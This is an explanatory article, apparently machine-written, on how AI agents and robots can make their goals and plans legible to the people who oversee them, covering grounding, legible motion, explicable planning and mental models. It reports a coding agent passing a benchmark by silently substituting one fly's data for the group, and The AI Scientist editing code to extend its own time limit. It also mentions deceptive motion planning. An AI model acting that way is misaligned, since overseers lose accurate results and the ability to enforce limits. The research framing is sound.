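# How AI Agents Can Make Their Work Understandable to the People Who Steer Them

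## Goals, plans and common ground in joint work

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from a person, turns it into a plan and carries out the plan through actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Most current agents pair a large language model, which interprets the goal and chooses the steps, with software that executes those steps. The person usually still wants to be able to narrow the task, stop a damaging step or send back a bad result. Steering means changing what an agent does, before, during or after a run, so that it serves the person's goals.

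How well a person can steer an agent depends partly on the available controls and partly on whether the person understands what the agent is doing. Research on that understanding comes from the psychology of conversation, robotics, automated planning, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and, most recently, experiments with language-model agents.

### One fly in place of the group

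In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology team that tests how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. For one task, the lab had filmed fruit flies while a small LED switched on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off. The lab normally averages each fly's speeds first, then averages those values across the flies.

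The agent skipped the per-fly step. It picked one fly with a heavily labelled track and in effect copied that fly's data for all the others. This fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the values fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the run passed with a tidy output file. The team found the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers. The result was, in a phrase from the fieldwork, "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another video, the same shortcut could produce an equally tidy file with a badly wrong answer.

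Someone looking at a finished file can easily confuse the run's goal, plan, execution and output. The goal here was to compare movement across the group. The plan is the sequence of steps meant to reach the goal, and the team expected a plan that included a per-fly average. Execution is carrying out the steps, in this case by running code on the tracking data. The output was the file of averages.

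A run can also leave records, and it matters who writes them. Software around the agent keeps the action log, which lists the commands that ran. The interface shows the user a trace, which is some account of plans, reasoning and actions. The agent writes the self-report, a closing message about what it did and what resulted. In a self-report on the fly task, the agent could have accurately stated that it had compared speeds with the light on and off and saved the results, but nobody could have spotted the missing step from that statement. A full log of the executed code would have contained the evidence, but a reader would have needed time and knowledge of biology to find it.

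Passi and Singh call the gap between what a person asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. When the model turns the goal into a plan, it may misread the person's intent or fill in a missing detail with a bad assumption. During execution, a tool may fail or the agent may lose track of information it needs. The gap exists because someone who gives an agent a goal, unlike someone who runs a fixed script, delegates discretion over which procedure to follow as well as the action itself.

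The laboratory team argued about whether to write the procedure into the goal. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Ordinary users have a different problem, because spelling out every step is already a good part of the work. In one small experiment the agent did a little worse on the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt took more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of running a model). Detailed instructions therefore seem to narrow the gap, but they cost more to run and help only where the person foresees which steps need spelling out, and few biologists would think to forbid the agent to use one fly as the whole group.

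### Evidence of having been understood

People face a version of this problem whenever they do something together. In joint work, each party's actions depend on the other's. Two pianists playing a duet, for example, must agree on the piece and keep time with each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that all such activity rests on common ground, which it defines as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. People add to their common ground through a process called grounding.

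Clark and Brennan open with an example from a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara answers "have a car?", and Alan says "yeah" before she says no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had at first only presented a question, and that it became a contribution to the conversation once Barbara had given evidence of understanding it. The usual view is that he asked the question when he uttered it. On their account, every contribution therefore has a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. Between the two, the listener may have noticed nothing, noticed that something was said, heard the words correctly, or understood what the speaker meant, and the speaker cannot directly observe which.

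A lack of complaint is poor evidence of understanding, since a listener may have misunderstood without realising it. People look instead for positive evidence, such as an acknowledgement, continued attention or a next remark that fits. How much they want depends on the stakes, because they need only understanding "sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the operator's number back more than 70 per cent of the time, but people don't usually repeat gossip back to check it. People also try to minimise the total work for both sides, so a speaker will often offer a rough description and let the listener query it rather than work out a perfect one.

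*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) applies the theory to machines. In one example, a user named Don wants to copy two files into a directory named "public" but has forgotten to create it. The computer treats "public" as a file name, writes the first file there, and then overwrites it with the second. It shows only a prompt after each command. Both commands are valid, so the system has no error to detect. Only Don could recognize the mistake, but the prompt gives him no sign of it. A message such as "Overwrite file: public?" would have given him clues that "public" was a file and that something was about to be destroyed.

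Brennan's remedy, developed with Eric Hulteen, follows a command through eight states. These run from the system not attending, through receiving, recognising and interpreting the input, to forming an intention, acting and reporting. The system should tell the user about the first state it fails to complete. Before carrying out a risky command, it should also show its interpretation and wait for confirmation. Confirming every command would be tedious, so the amount of feedback should depend on how serious a misunderstanding would be and how often the system has recently gone wrong.

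The fly case is like Don's mishap, but with a longer chain of steps. Here, though, repeating the instruction would not have helped, because "compare movement with the light on and off" fits both the agent's procedure and the team's. Useful evidence has to be detailed enough to distinguish the two readings. The number of flies behind each average would have distinguished them.

Whether a person and a machine can have common ground depends partly on the definition. Brennan reserves the term for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, use it for operational alignment, for example on the state of the world or the likely outcomes of an action, without suggesting that agents understand as people do. This weaker sense is enough for steering because it covers what the person and the agent can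 both take as settled about the goal and how to reach it.

Language models do not reliably build even this much. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made far fewer grounding acts than people and tended to proceed as though common ground already existed. Agents could address this by asking more clarifying questions, but the paper warns that a person who has answered an agent's questions may feel understood and put less effort into checking the agent's answer.

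*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) applies a stricter test, whether the two parties can complete a task together. In the study, 40 people solved puzzles by text chat with GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed. A Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces and guided a Worker who held 24 pieces, many of them alike. The person could take either role. In half the pairings, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's board, and those pairs more often matched the target exactly, as earlier studies of human pairs would predict. Unlike in studies of human pairs, accuracy did not improve significantly over the four puzzles, and pairs without the shared view did not use significantly more words to compensate. With only 20 people in each viewing condition, the study could have missed these two effects, so the benefit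 of seeing the work is the firmer result.

Common ground also has to last. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep a memory across conversations. In a typical scenario, the agent proposes to decline all future cold sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without responding in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. The pair counts as correct only if the agent gets both right.

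An agent that ignored the user's reply and acted with probability *p*, asking otherwise, would get a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Chen and colleagues tested four small models with six memory arrangements, and the best score was 0.23. The models scored 0.03 to 0.14 when given the full conversation, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation.

Performance improved when the agent kept an explicit ledger of who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied, and when a check was added before consequential actions. With the full conversation available, the two measures together raised one model's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and another's from 0.13 to 0.49. The histories were synthetic, and larger models may well do better. Still, when two complete personal agents in the study retained unaccepted proposals, they filed at least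 86 per cent of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. If a person later asked such an agent why it had turned a salesman away, it might wrongly say that it was following instructions.

### What person and agent must tell each other

Bansal and colleagues describe what the person and the agent need to communicate at each stage of a run. At the start, the person needs to tell the agent what to achieve and which preferences to respect, and to learn what the agent can do and what it is about to do. While the agent works, the person needs to know what it is doing. Afterwards, the person needs to know whether the agent achieved the goal and what else it changed, and needs to be able to tell it what to do differently next time. At every stage, it is also difficult to let the person verify the agent's behaviour, to keep that behaviour consistent, and to decide how much detail to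 give and which past interactions to draw on.

These questions depend on one another. The biologists could not tell from the numbers whether the agent had achieved their goal, because the goal included a method they had not fully explained.

Much of this was already familiar to autopilot designers, but language-model agents change the problem. Older planning programs took their goals as logical conditions in a formal language, and voice assistants matched a request to one of a fixed set of skills, such as setting an alarm, so both left little room for misreading. A language-model agent accepts an ordinary sentence that many plans would satisfy. Bansal and colleagues imagine one that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights, a distant resort and guided tours. An agent can also follow different procedures each time it is given the same request, so a person can infer less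 from one good result than they could with a fixed program.

Agents also act through tools, so the effects of their mistakes can last beyond the conversation. An agent sent to book a flight might sign its user up for a credit card because the card lowers the fare. Tools also make an agent's abilities harder to judge. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset of leaf measurements, it charted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. Knowing that it could browse was therefore no help in predicting whether it could chart the real data.

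The warning light on an older machine showed what a sensor or a designer's rule had registered, whereas the model that chooses a language-model agent's steps can also write the description of them. Passi and Singh consider such descriptions a poor basis for an audit because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. For example, a model that mistakenly treated one fly as representative of the group might describe its work as an average over flies, even with no deception involved, so its account would not expose the misunderstanding.

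### From noticing to correcting

A person can correct an agent's divergence from the goal only after noticing it, which takes information they can understand while there is still time to act. The agent then has to respond properly to the correction. Passi and Singh, who use "steering" more narrowly for control set up before a run, similarly argue that intervention depends on knowledge of the system, observation of its actions and control over its behaviour. Without the first two, a person with a pause button cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders tend to supply such controls first, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of what an agent has done.

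People may have the information about an agent's work and still be unable to use it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read a log of 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. How a reader interprets such a record also depends on their mental model, the working picture they have of what the agent can do and how it will behave.

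The first step of the argument has exceptions. A spending cap or a locked directory works even if no one notices anything, and an automatic check can detect what a person would otherwise have to notice. But these limits and checks have to be set up correctly in advance. The fly benchmark had an automatic check, and the run passed it.

Designers of human–machine teams ask for directability as well as observability and predictability, because people may be able to see what an agent is doing and still be unable to redirect it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. In testing, when experiments went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers could see what had happened,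 but the limit was in code the system could change.

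## Actions that show what the agent is aiming at

If a person can tell from an agent's first few actions what it is aiming at, they have time to stop it before it finishes. Roboticists worked out the mathematics of this for robot arms, which often have to reach for things next to people without explaining what they are doing.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Legibility, broadly, is how well an observer can work out what an agent is doing and aiming at from what it shows. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) uses the word more narrowly, for motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. For example, someone who sees beans go into a grinder infers that coffee is coming. The paper calls motion predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, as when someone who knows that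 a friend is making coffee expects beans to go into the grinder.

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, a longer account of the same research, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare the two properties to handwriting. People write their diaries in quick, habitual handwriting, as a friend would predict, and write more carefully when someone else has to read the page.

The two can conflict when a robot reaches for the right-hand of two bottles standing close together. Anyone who knows the goal will expect a straight reach, but for most of the way that motion would serve almost as well for the left-hand bottle. If the arm swings out to the right first, the goal is clear early, but the motion looks odd.

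The conflict disappears when the efficient routes to the possible goals barely overlap. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a corridor, where a robot heading efficiently for one end cannot also be heading efficiently for the other. The conflict can also disappear when the goal is the middle of three objects in a row. The straight path is then the most legible, because any bend would suggest one of the neighbouring objects.

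### How an observer weighs the goals

The calculation assumes an observer who expects the robot to keep its costs low, though not perfectly. Cost might mean the length of the path or how jerky it is. The observer treats a path as exponentially less likely the more it costs. Bayes' rule then gives, to a good approximation, the probability of each goal *G*:

P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−*w*(*G*))

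Here P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and *w*(*G*) is how much the robot has wasted if *G* is its goal:

*w*(*G*) = cost of the path so far + cheapest cost from here to *G* − cheapest cost from the start to *G*

Dividing by the total over all the candidate goals makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the observer initially thinks the two bottles are equally likely to be the goal. Early in a straight reach, the robot has wasted nothing if its goal is the right-hand bottle and, say, 0.2 if its goal is the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand bottle is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55, barely above the initial 0.5. If the arm swings out instead, it wastes 0.5 if the goal is the right-hand bottle and 2.5 if the goal is the left-hand one. The probability depends only on the difference between these two numbers, so it rises to 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or about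 0.88.

The swing adds 0.5 to the motion's cost, which makes the motion less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−cost), so the swing lowers that score by about 39 per cent.

Their legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) shrinks over time. One choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. A rough version takes a weighted average of the observer's belief at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the straight reach gives the right-hand bottle probabilities of 0.55, 0.73 and 0.98, it scores 0.68. If the swing gives 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, it scores 0.92. Both movements end at 0.98, so the difference in score comes entirely from the first two moments.

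To find a legible path, the robot starts from the most efficient one and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. These adjustments produce exaggerated motion like that in cartoons, although nobody programmed the exaggeration in.

### What people inferred from the motion

Dragan and colleagues tested whether predictability and legibility differ for real observers. They made videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head was out of shot, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. For each of the three, one path scored higher on predictability and another scored higher on legibility.

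The researchers recruited 432 people online and divided them between two tasks. In the first, people knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. In the second, they did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came.

The predictable paths matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. In the guessing task, the mean score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would score about 2.5. Both differences between the paths were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path explained about 2 per cent of the variation in each measure.

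HERB was also an exception, since people found its curved path at least as predictable as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on what the observer regards as efficient, and people may not agree on that for an unfamiliar robot.

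Legible motion made a much larger difference in a study where the robot acted on a guess about what the person wanted. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object the person wants and helps to reach it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the help so that the arm's motion also showed which object the robot had inferred. In a simulation with two targets close together, they paused each trial halfway and asked the 20 participants which target the robot had inferred. Participants were right in 54 per cent of trials with ordinary, efficient help, which is close to chance, and in 96 to 99 per cent with legible help.

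Another 15 people used a real robot arm. Legible help reduced the effort they put into the controls by 27 per cent, although each trial took 12 per cent longer. Liu and colleagues think people let go of the controls sooner because they could see that the robot had understood them. However, some participants in the simulation found the strongest legibility setting too assertive.

Liu and colleagues did not test the important case for steering, a robot that has confidently settled on the wrong object. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In that study, 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push it back on course when they saw fit. Depending on the group, the arm moved directly, legibly, or misleadingly (heading first for holes it was not going to use). The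 researchers expected legible motion to bring earlier corrections and fewer misjudgements, but found no evidence of either.

With only ten people in each of the six groups, the study could have missed a real effect. But the timing suggests another explanation. People stepped in when, on average, only 4 to 16 per cent of the path remained, whether the motion was direct or legible. An early clue to the goal was of little use if they were going to wait that long anyway, perhaps because a shape does no harm until it lands in the wrong hole.

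An agent can also make the wrong thing clear. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a narrow hallway while a robot came the other way. The robot always went to the other end of the hallway, so people had little reason to wonder about its destination. When its motion emphasised that destination, they rated its competence at 4.6 on a nine-point scale. When it signalled which side it would pass on and adapted its choice to the walker, they rated its competence at about 5.7 and walked more smoothly. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, though they did not consistently rate it more highly.

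### From motion to plans and teams

A plan made of separate actions has no curve to exaggerate, but an observer can still compare how well the actions fit each goal. Legibility differs from explicability, which is how closely a plan matches the one the observer would expect. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström show how to compute legible plans with standard planning programs. These programs take a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and search for an efficient sequence that reaches the goal.

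Their method first generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. It then works through each plan step by step, and at every step it calculates a ratio for each candidate goal:

*R* = cost of the cheapest plan ÷ cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far

A ratio *R* of 1 means that the actions fit an efficient plan for that goal. Suppose the most efficient plans for two goals each take 10 units of effort, and the actions so far would raise the total for the second goal to 12.5 but leave the first unchanged. The ratios are then 1 and 0.8. The simulated observer assigns each goal a probability proportional to exp(*R*/τ), and a smaller τ makes it more confident in the goal with the higher ratio. With τ at 0.1, the first goal gets a probability of 0.88. The method scores each plan by how closely the observer's beliefs match the true goal, averaged over all the steps,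 minus a penalty for length. It then picks the plan with the highest score.

Persiani and Hellström tried this in nine standard test domains. With 200 plans to choose from and no length penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest ones and 2.09 times as long. The trade-off varied widely between domains. In the campus domain, plans became 32 per cent more legible with only 10 per cent more actions. In block-stacking, they became 2.44 times as legible but 6.24 times as long, because loops of actions can keep raising the legibility score. A person would probably find such a plan baffling. With a small length penalty, plans across the nine domains were on average 1.16 times as legible as the shortest ones and 1.36 times as long. The observer was simulated throughout, so we don't yet know whether people would find even these plans clearer.

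A detour can be worth taking if it saves a partner time. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) paired a leader program that knew the order of the tasks with a follower that had to infer it from the leader's moves. In one game, the two had to meet at each of six food items on a grid to pick it up. A legible leader favoured moves that would be unlikely if it were heading for any other item, so it tended to steer clear of the rest. With this leader, the follower identified the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest grids. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes and did about equally well on the other two.

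The benefit was weaker in a game with opponents, where two hunters had to catch seven fleeing prey. A legible leader cut the average number of steps from about 113 to 90 on the smallest grid but made no significant difference on the two larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that, on large grids, a leader that went straight for the prey gave them less chance to cluster, which made up for its less informative moves. In both games, the observer was a program that updated its beliefs from the leader's moves as the game went on, so a person who checks only occasionally may benefit less.

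### When the observer's assumptions fail

The formula divides all the probability among the goals on the observer's list, so it goes wrong if the true goal is missing. Suppose the robot is reaching for a cloth that the observer has overlooked. Its path so far wastes 3 if the right-hand bottle is the goal and 5 if the left-hand one is. Neither goal explains the path well, but the difference in waste is 2, so the right-hand bottle still gets 0.88. Adding a third option, "something else", that is equally likely at the outset and has a fixed waste of 2 would reduce that to 0.26 and give the new option 0.71.

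People do seem to consider that the dot may be heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa set seven limits on how inefficient the dot's path could be, and collected guesses from 297 people. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then named the goal. With a limit of 320, they were less confident and less often right than with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore recommend limiting exaggeration, since their model of the observer holds only for motion that is still fairly predictable.

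Observers can also infer a goal that the agent does not have. *Can you see how I learn?*, a 2025 study of people watching a learning agent, reports one inference that the agent aimed to reach an exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of its reward. Someone who believed that might see no need to keep the agent away from a hazard.

An observer who knows the agent's possible goals may still misjudge how much effort each action takes. In an example from Persiani and Hellström, a scout robot searches a dangerous building while a commander follows it on a map that shows none of the obstacles. If the robot goes around rubble, the commander may think it is heading for another room. If the detour looks 2 units more wasteful as a route to the true room than as a route to the other one, the commander will give the true room a probability of only 0.12, even though the robot has taken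 the sensible route.

Persiani and Hellström propose judging legibility by the robot's estimate of how the commander pictures the robot. In their example, the robot takes a less efficient route over some obstacles because that route looks right on the commander's map. The method is only as good as the estimate, and *SLOT-V* (2022) points out that researchers have often written these models of the observer by hand.

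The problem is harder with several observers, because they may stand in different places and expect different things. A swing to the right is obvious from the front but much less obvious from the side. *Through the Clutter* (2024) describes an earlier method that looks for the best motion for the whole group of observers. A motion that works well for the group overall can still badly mislead one person, which matters if that person has the stop button.

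An agent that can calculate how to inform an observer can also calculate how to mislead one. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics to deception, and Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati have built planners that reveal a goal to friends while hiding it from adversaries. The commander's 0.12 came from missing rubble, but a deliberate feint could produce the same figure. Feints tend to take the least effort at the start of a movement, when every goal is still within easy reach, and the legibility score gives the most weight to those early moments.

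An observer who has reason to distrust an agent should rely more on actions that would be hard to undo. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, misleading motion did not measurably increase the number of errors participants missed, but participants could wait to see where each shape ended up. However, an observer who discounts early signals will also learn less from an honest agent.

### Tool calls as evidence of a goal

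A language-model agent's tool calls, like physical movements, can fit one goal better than another. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out the old reports", meaning that it should archive them and delete some temporary files. If the agent deletes the temporary files first, the user cannot tell whether it will delete the reports next. If it first copies the reports into an archive folder, the user has much less reason to worry, because the copying would be wasted effort if the agent meant to destroy them. This order requires no extra calls. In a similar example from Faria and colleagues, collecting all the pieces of a cabinet's frame first shows a partner which part is being assembled.

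An agent can often order its work this way, starting with the calls that show which of several plausible goals it is pursuing and leaving irreversible calls for later. Extra calls made only to signal the goal are riskier than a robot's detour, since a call may spend money or change a file.

Calls are also much easier to miss than a moving arm. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants overlooked quick actions on web pages, such as adding items to a shopping cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. The legibility score gives more weight to early moments, on the assumption that somebody is watching. A well-chosen first call doesn't help a user who comes back to a finished run, unless the agent paused after that call.

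When an observer sees only part of what an agent does, the effect on legibility is hard to predict. When Persiani and Hellström hid 80 per cent of the actions and their details from the simulated observer, the advantage of legible plans fell from 3.08 times to 1.15 times in the logistics domain but rose from nothing to 1.16 times in the intrusion domain. Another program could watch every call on the user's behalf, but it would need to be good at inferring goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models did worse at this as plans grew longer and the number of candidate goals grew, even in familiar planning domains.

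People also have a rough sense of what an efficient reach looks like, but few have a similar sense of what efficient software work looks like. An agent may read 400 files because reading takes it little effort. A user who would read that many only before a complete overhaul may conclude that an overhaul is coming. People had the same difficulty with HERB. Briefly stating the goal is an easier remedy than rearranging the agent's calls, though the calls are still worth watching because the statement may be wrong.

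Like the walkers in the hallway, the biologists with the fruit-fly videos needed a signal of how the agent would proceed rather than what it was aiming at. The agent could have given them one by making a call that loaded a single fly's track.

An agent can make a valid series of tool calls that serves a goal the user did not intend, which *GIST-CMTF* (2026) calls wrong-goal execution. An attentive user might notice this if the early calls are clear. But if the request fits several goals, the agent can find out which one is right before it acts, so the method in *GIST-CMTF* includes asking a clarifying question among the agent's possible actions.

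## When a person's picture of the agent is wrong

A person can know exactly what an agent's goal is and still misjudge its plan. Suppose a rescue robot has to photograph a room in a damaged building, and its commander follows it on a map that predates the damage. The map shows a clear corridor that should take the robot 6 minutes. Rubble now fills that corridor, and crawling through it would take 18 minutes, so the robot climbs a back staircase instead, which takes 10. A commander who doesn't know about the rubble may think the robot has made a mistake and order it back to the corridor, losing at least 8 minutes.

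### Three models of one task

The problem is the commander's mental model of the robot. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) uses the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's definition of a mental model as an internal representation of some external reality, which people build to understand and reason about that reality. A mental model may be incomplete, and it need not consist of rules.

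Team members have a shared mental model when their pictures of the task and of one another are similar enough to give them the same expectations. Those pictures can match and still be wrong. If the robot's map also showed a clear corridor, the robot and the commander would both expect a 6-minute trip, and the robot would run into the rubble.

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on planning for agents that work with people, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish three models. The first is the agent's own model of the task, which contains the goal, the starting situation and the available actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. The second is the person's model of the agent, which contains what the person believes those things to be. The third is the agent's estimate of the person's model, which the agent needs because it can't access that model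 directly. Persiani and Hellström call this estimate a second-order theory of mind because it is a model of someone else's model.

In the example, the corridor takes 18 minutes in the robot's model and 6 in the commander's. If the robot thinks the commander expects 6 minutes, it can predict that taking the stairs will look odd to the commander. If it thinks the commander expects 18, perhaps because its software assumes that someone has reported the rubble, it will climb the stairs without explaining why.

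### Acting as expected, or explaining

Explicable planning, in which the agent does what the person expects, is one of two remedies that planning researchers have worked out for a mismatch. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) look for a plan that the agent can carry out and that is close to the one the person expects. They usually measure closeness by how much worse the plan is than the best plan in the person's model. On the commander's map, the corridor is the best route and the staircase takes 4 minutes longer, so the corridor is the explicable choice, although it really takes 18 minutes instead of 10.

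The other remedy is to explain. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model that makes the agent's plan look best to the person too. The paper's method searches for the smallest such set. Here the robot only needs to tell the commander that rubble raises the time through the corridor from 6 minutes to 18. With that correction, the commander would also choose the 10-minute staircase. The robot may have found a flooded cellar as well, but the smallest explanation leaves it out because it has no bearing on the choice.

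*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* combines the two remedies. Its method considers plans that will look best to the person after hearing the explanation, and picks the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

number of facts to explain + α × extra cost to the agent

The constant α sets how many facts the robot should explain to save one minute. The staircase scores 1, for one fact and no wasted minutes. The corridor scores 8α, for no facts and 8 wasted minutes. The robot should choose the route with the lower score, so it should take the stairs and explain if α is above 1/8, and crawl through the rubble in the corridor if α is below 1/8. A robot with a poor radio link might need a low α.

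Sometimes no plan fits the person's expectations. In the paper's rescue example, the commander expects the robot to use a passage that is completely blocked. Even with the plan that needs the least explaining, the robot has to tell the commander one fact and clear rubble elsewhere along the way. With the most efficient plan, it has to tell the commander three facts, because that plan also uses two openings that are missing from the commander's map.

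Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off with 27 people, who each played the commander and judged 12 plans. Participants earned points for correctly saying whether a plan was the best available, and lost a few points whenever they asked for an explanation. The robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and took 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and took one fact, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and took none.

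The compromise plans shortened the explanations, but people asked for explanations about as often as they did with the most efficient plans. They asked less often about the explicable plans, but still about a third of the time, even though these were the best plans on the map they saw. The method relies on people being able to work out the best plan, and these participants evidently could not always do so. The comparison rests on only 25 cases with compromise plans and 40 with explicable ones.

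The formula also doesn't include the drawback that acting as expected leaves the person's picture wrong. If the robot crawls through the corridor without comment, the commander may later send a medical team through it too.

A person's expectations can also change during a run. The 2021 paper *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* describes a robot that collects valuables from a burning building. After the robot avoids one corridor near the fire, its supervisor is likely to conclude that it is keeping away from heat, so a later detour around the fire no longer looks strange. An agent may therefore need to explain only the first of several similar choices.

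### Learning where an agent goes wrong

A person who only accepts or rejects an agent's results can manage with a simpler picture that shows when the agent is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what makes an AI system's "error boundary", their term for the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, easy to learn.

Participants watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along a simulated assembly line. An AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Participants could instead press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. The defects followed a random rule, so participants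 could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

The researchers hired 25 people for each condition. Teams scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares" and "small circles". Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. For one participant, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The participant first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of the mistakes in roughly the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour was irrelevant.

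People also learned better when Marvin made mistakes only on objects inside the rule. Whether Marvin was wrong about 70, 85 or 100 per cent of those objects, the share of people who chose correctly rose with practice towards 100 per cent. When Marvin was also wrong about 15 per cent of the objects outside the rule, the share stayed close to 50 per cent. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting an object outside the rule now earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so people had less to gain from learning the rule. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who were not really trying, which probably makes the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

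An accurate picture can also go out of date. A companion study, published in shorter form as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), found that updating an AI system to a more accurate version can hurt the team's performance if the update introduces new errors where people have learned to trust the system.

Marvin's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in every 100, all of them small circles, and the user overrides exactly those. The user earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. An update then halves the errors to 10, all of them large squares. The user keeps accepting squares and overriding small circles, and now earns 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents. The update has raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent but cut the user's earnings by more than 60 per cent.

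The companion study measures an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. In this example that is 70 of 80, or 87.5 per cent. An update that fixed half the small circles and added no errors would score 100 per cent. The user would still earn 320 cents without learning anything new, and could earn up to 360 by working out which small circles to accept.

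Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions to avoid errors in cases where users already trust the system, even at some loss of accuracy. This resembles explicable planning, since the developer gives up some performance to match what people expect. Developers can also tell users what changed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions, based on developers' tests, of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. A note that Marvin now fails on large squares and gets small circles right would let the user earn 360 cents straight away.

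### How people picture language-model agents

Marvin's errors followed rules that a person could state in a few words. A language model's errors are harder to summarise, because the model fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at others that people find hard. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier.

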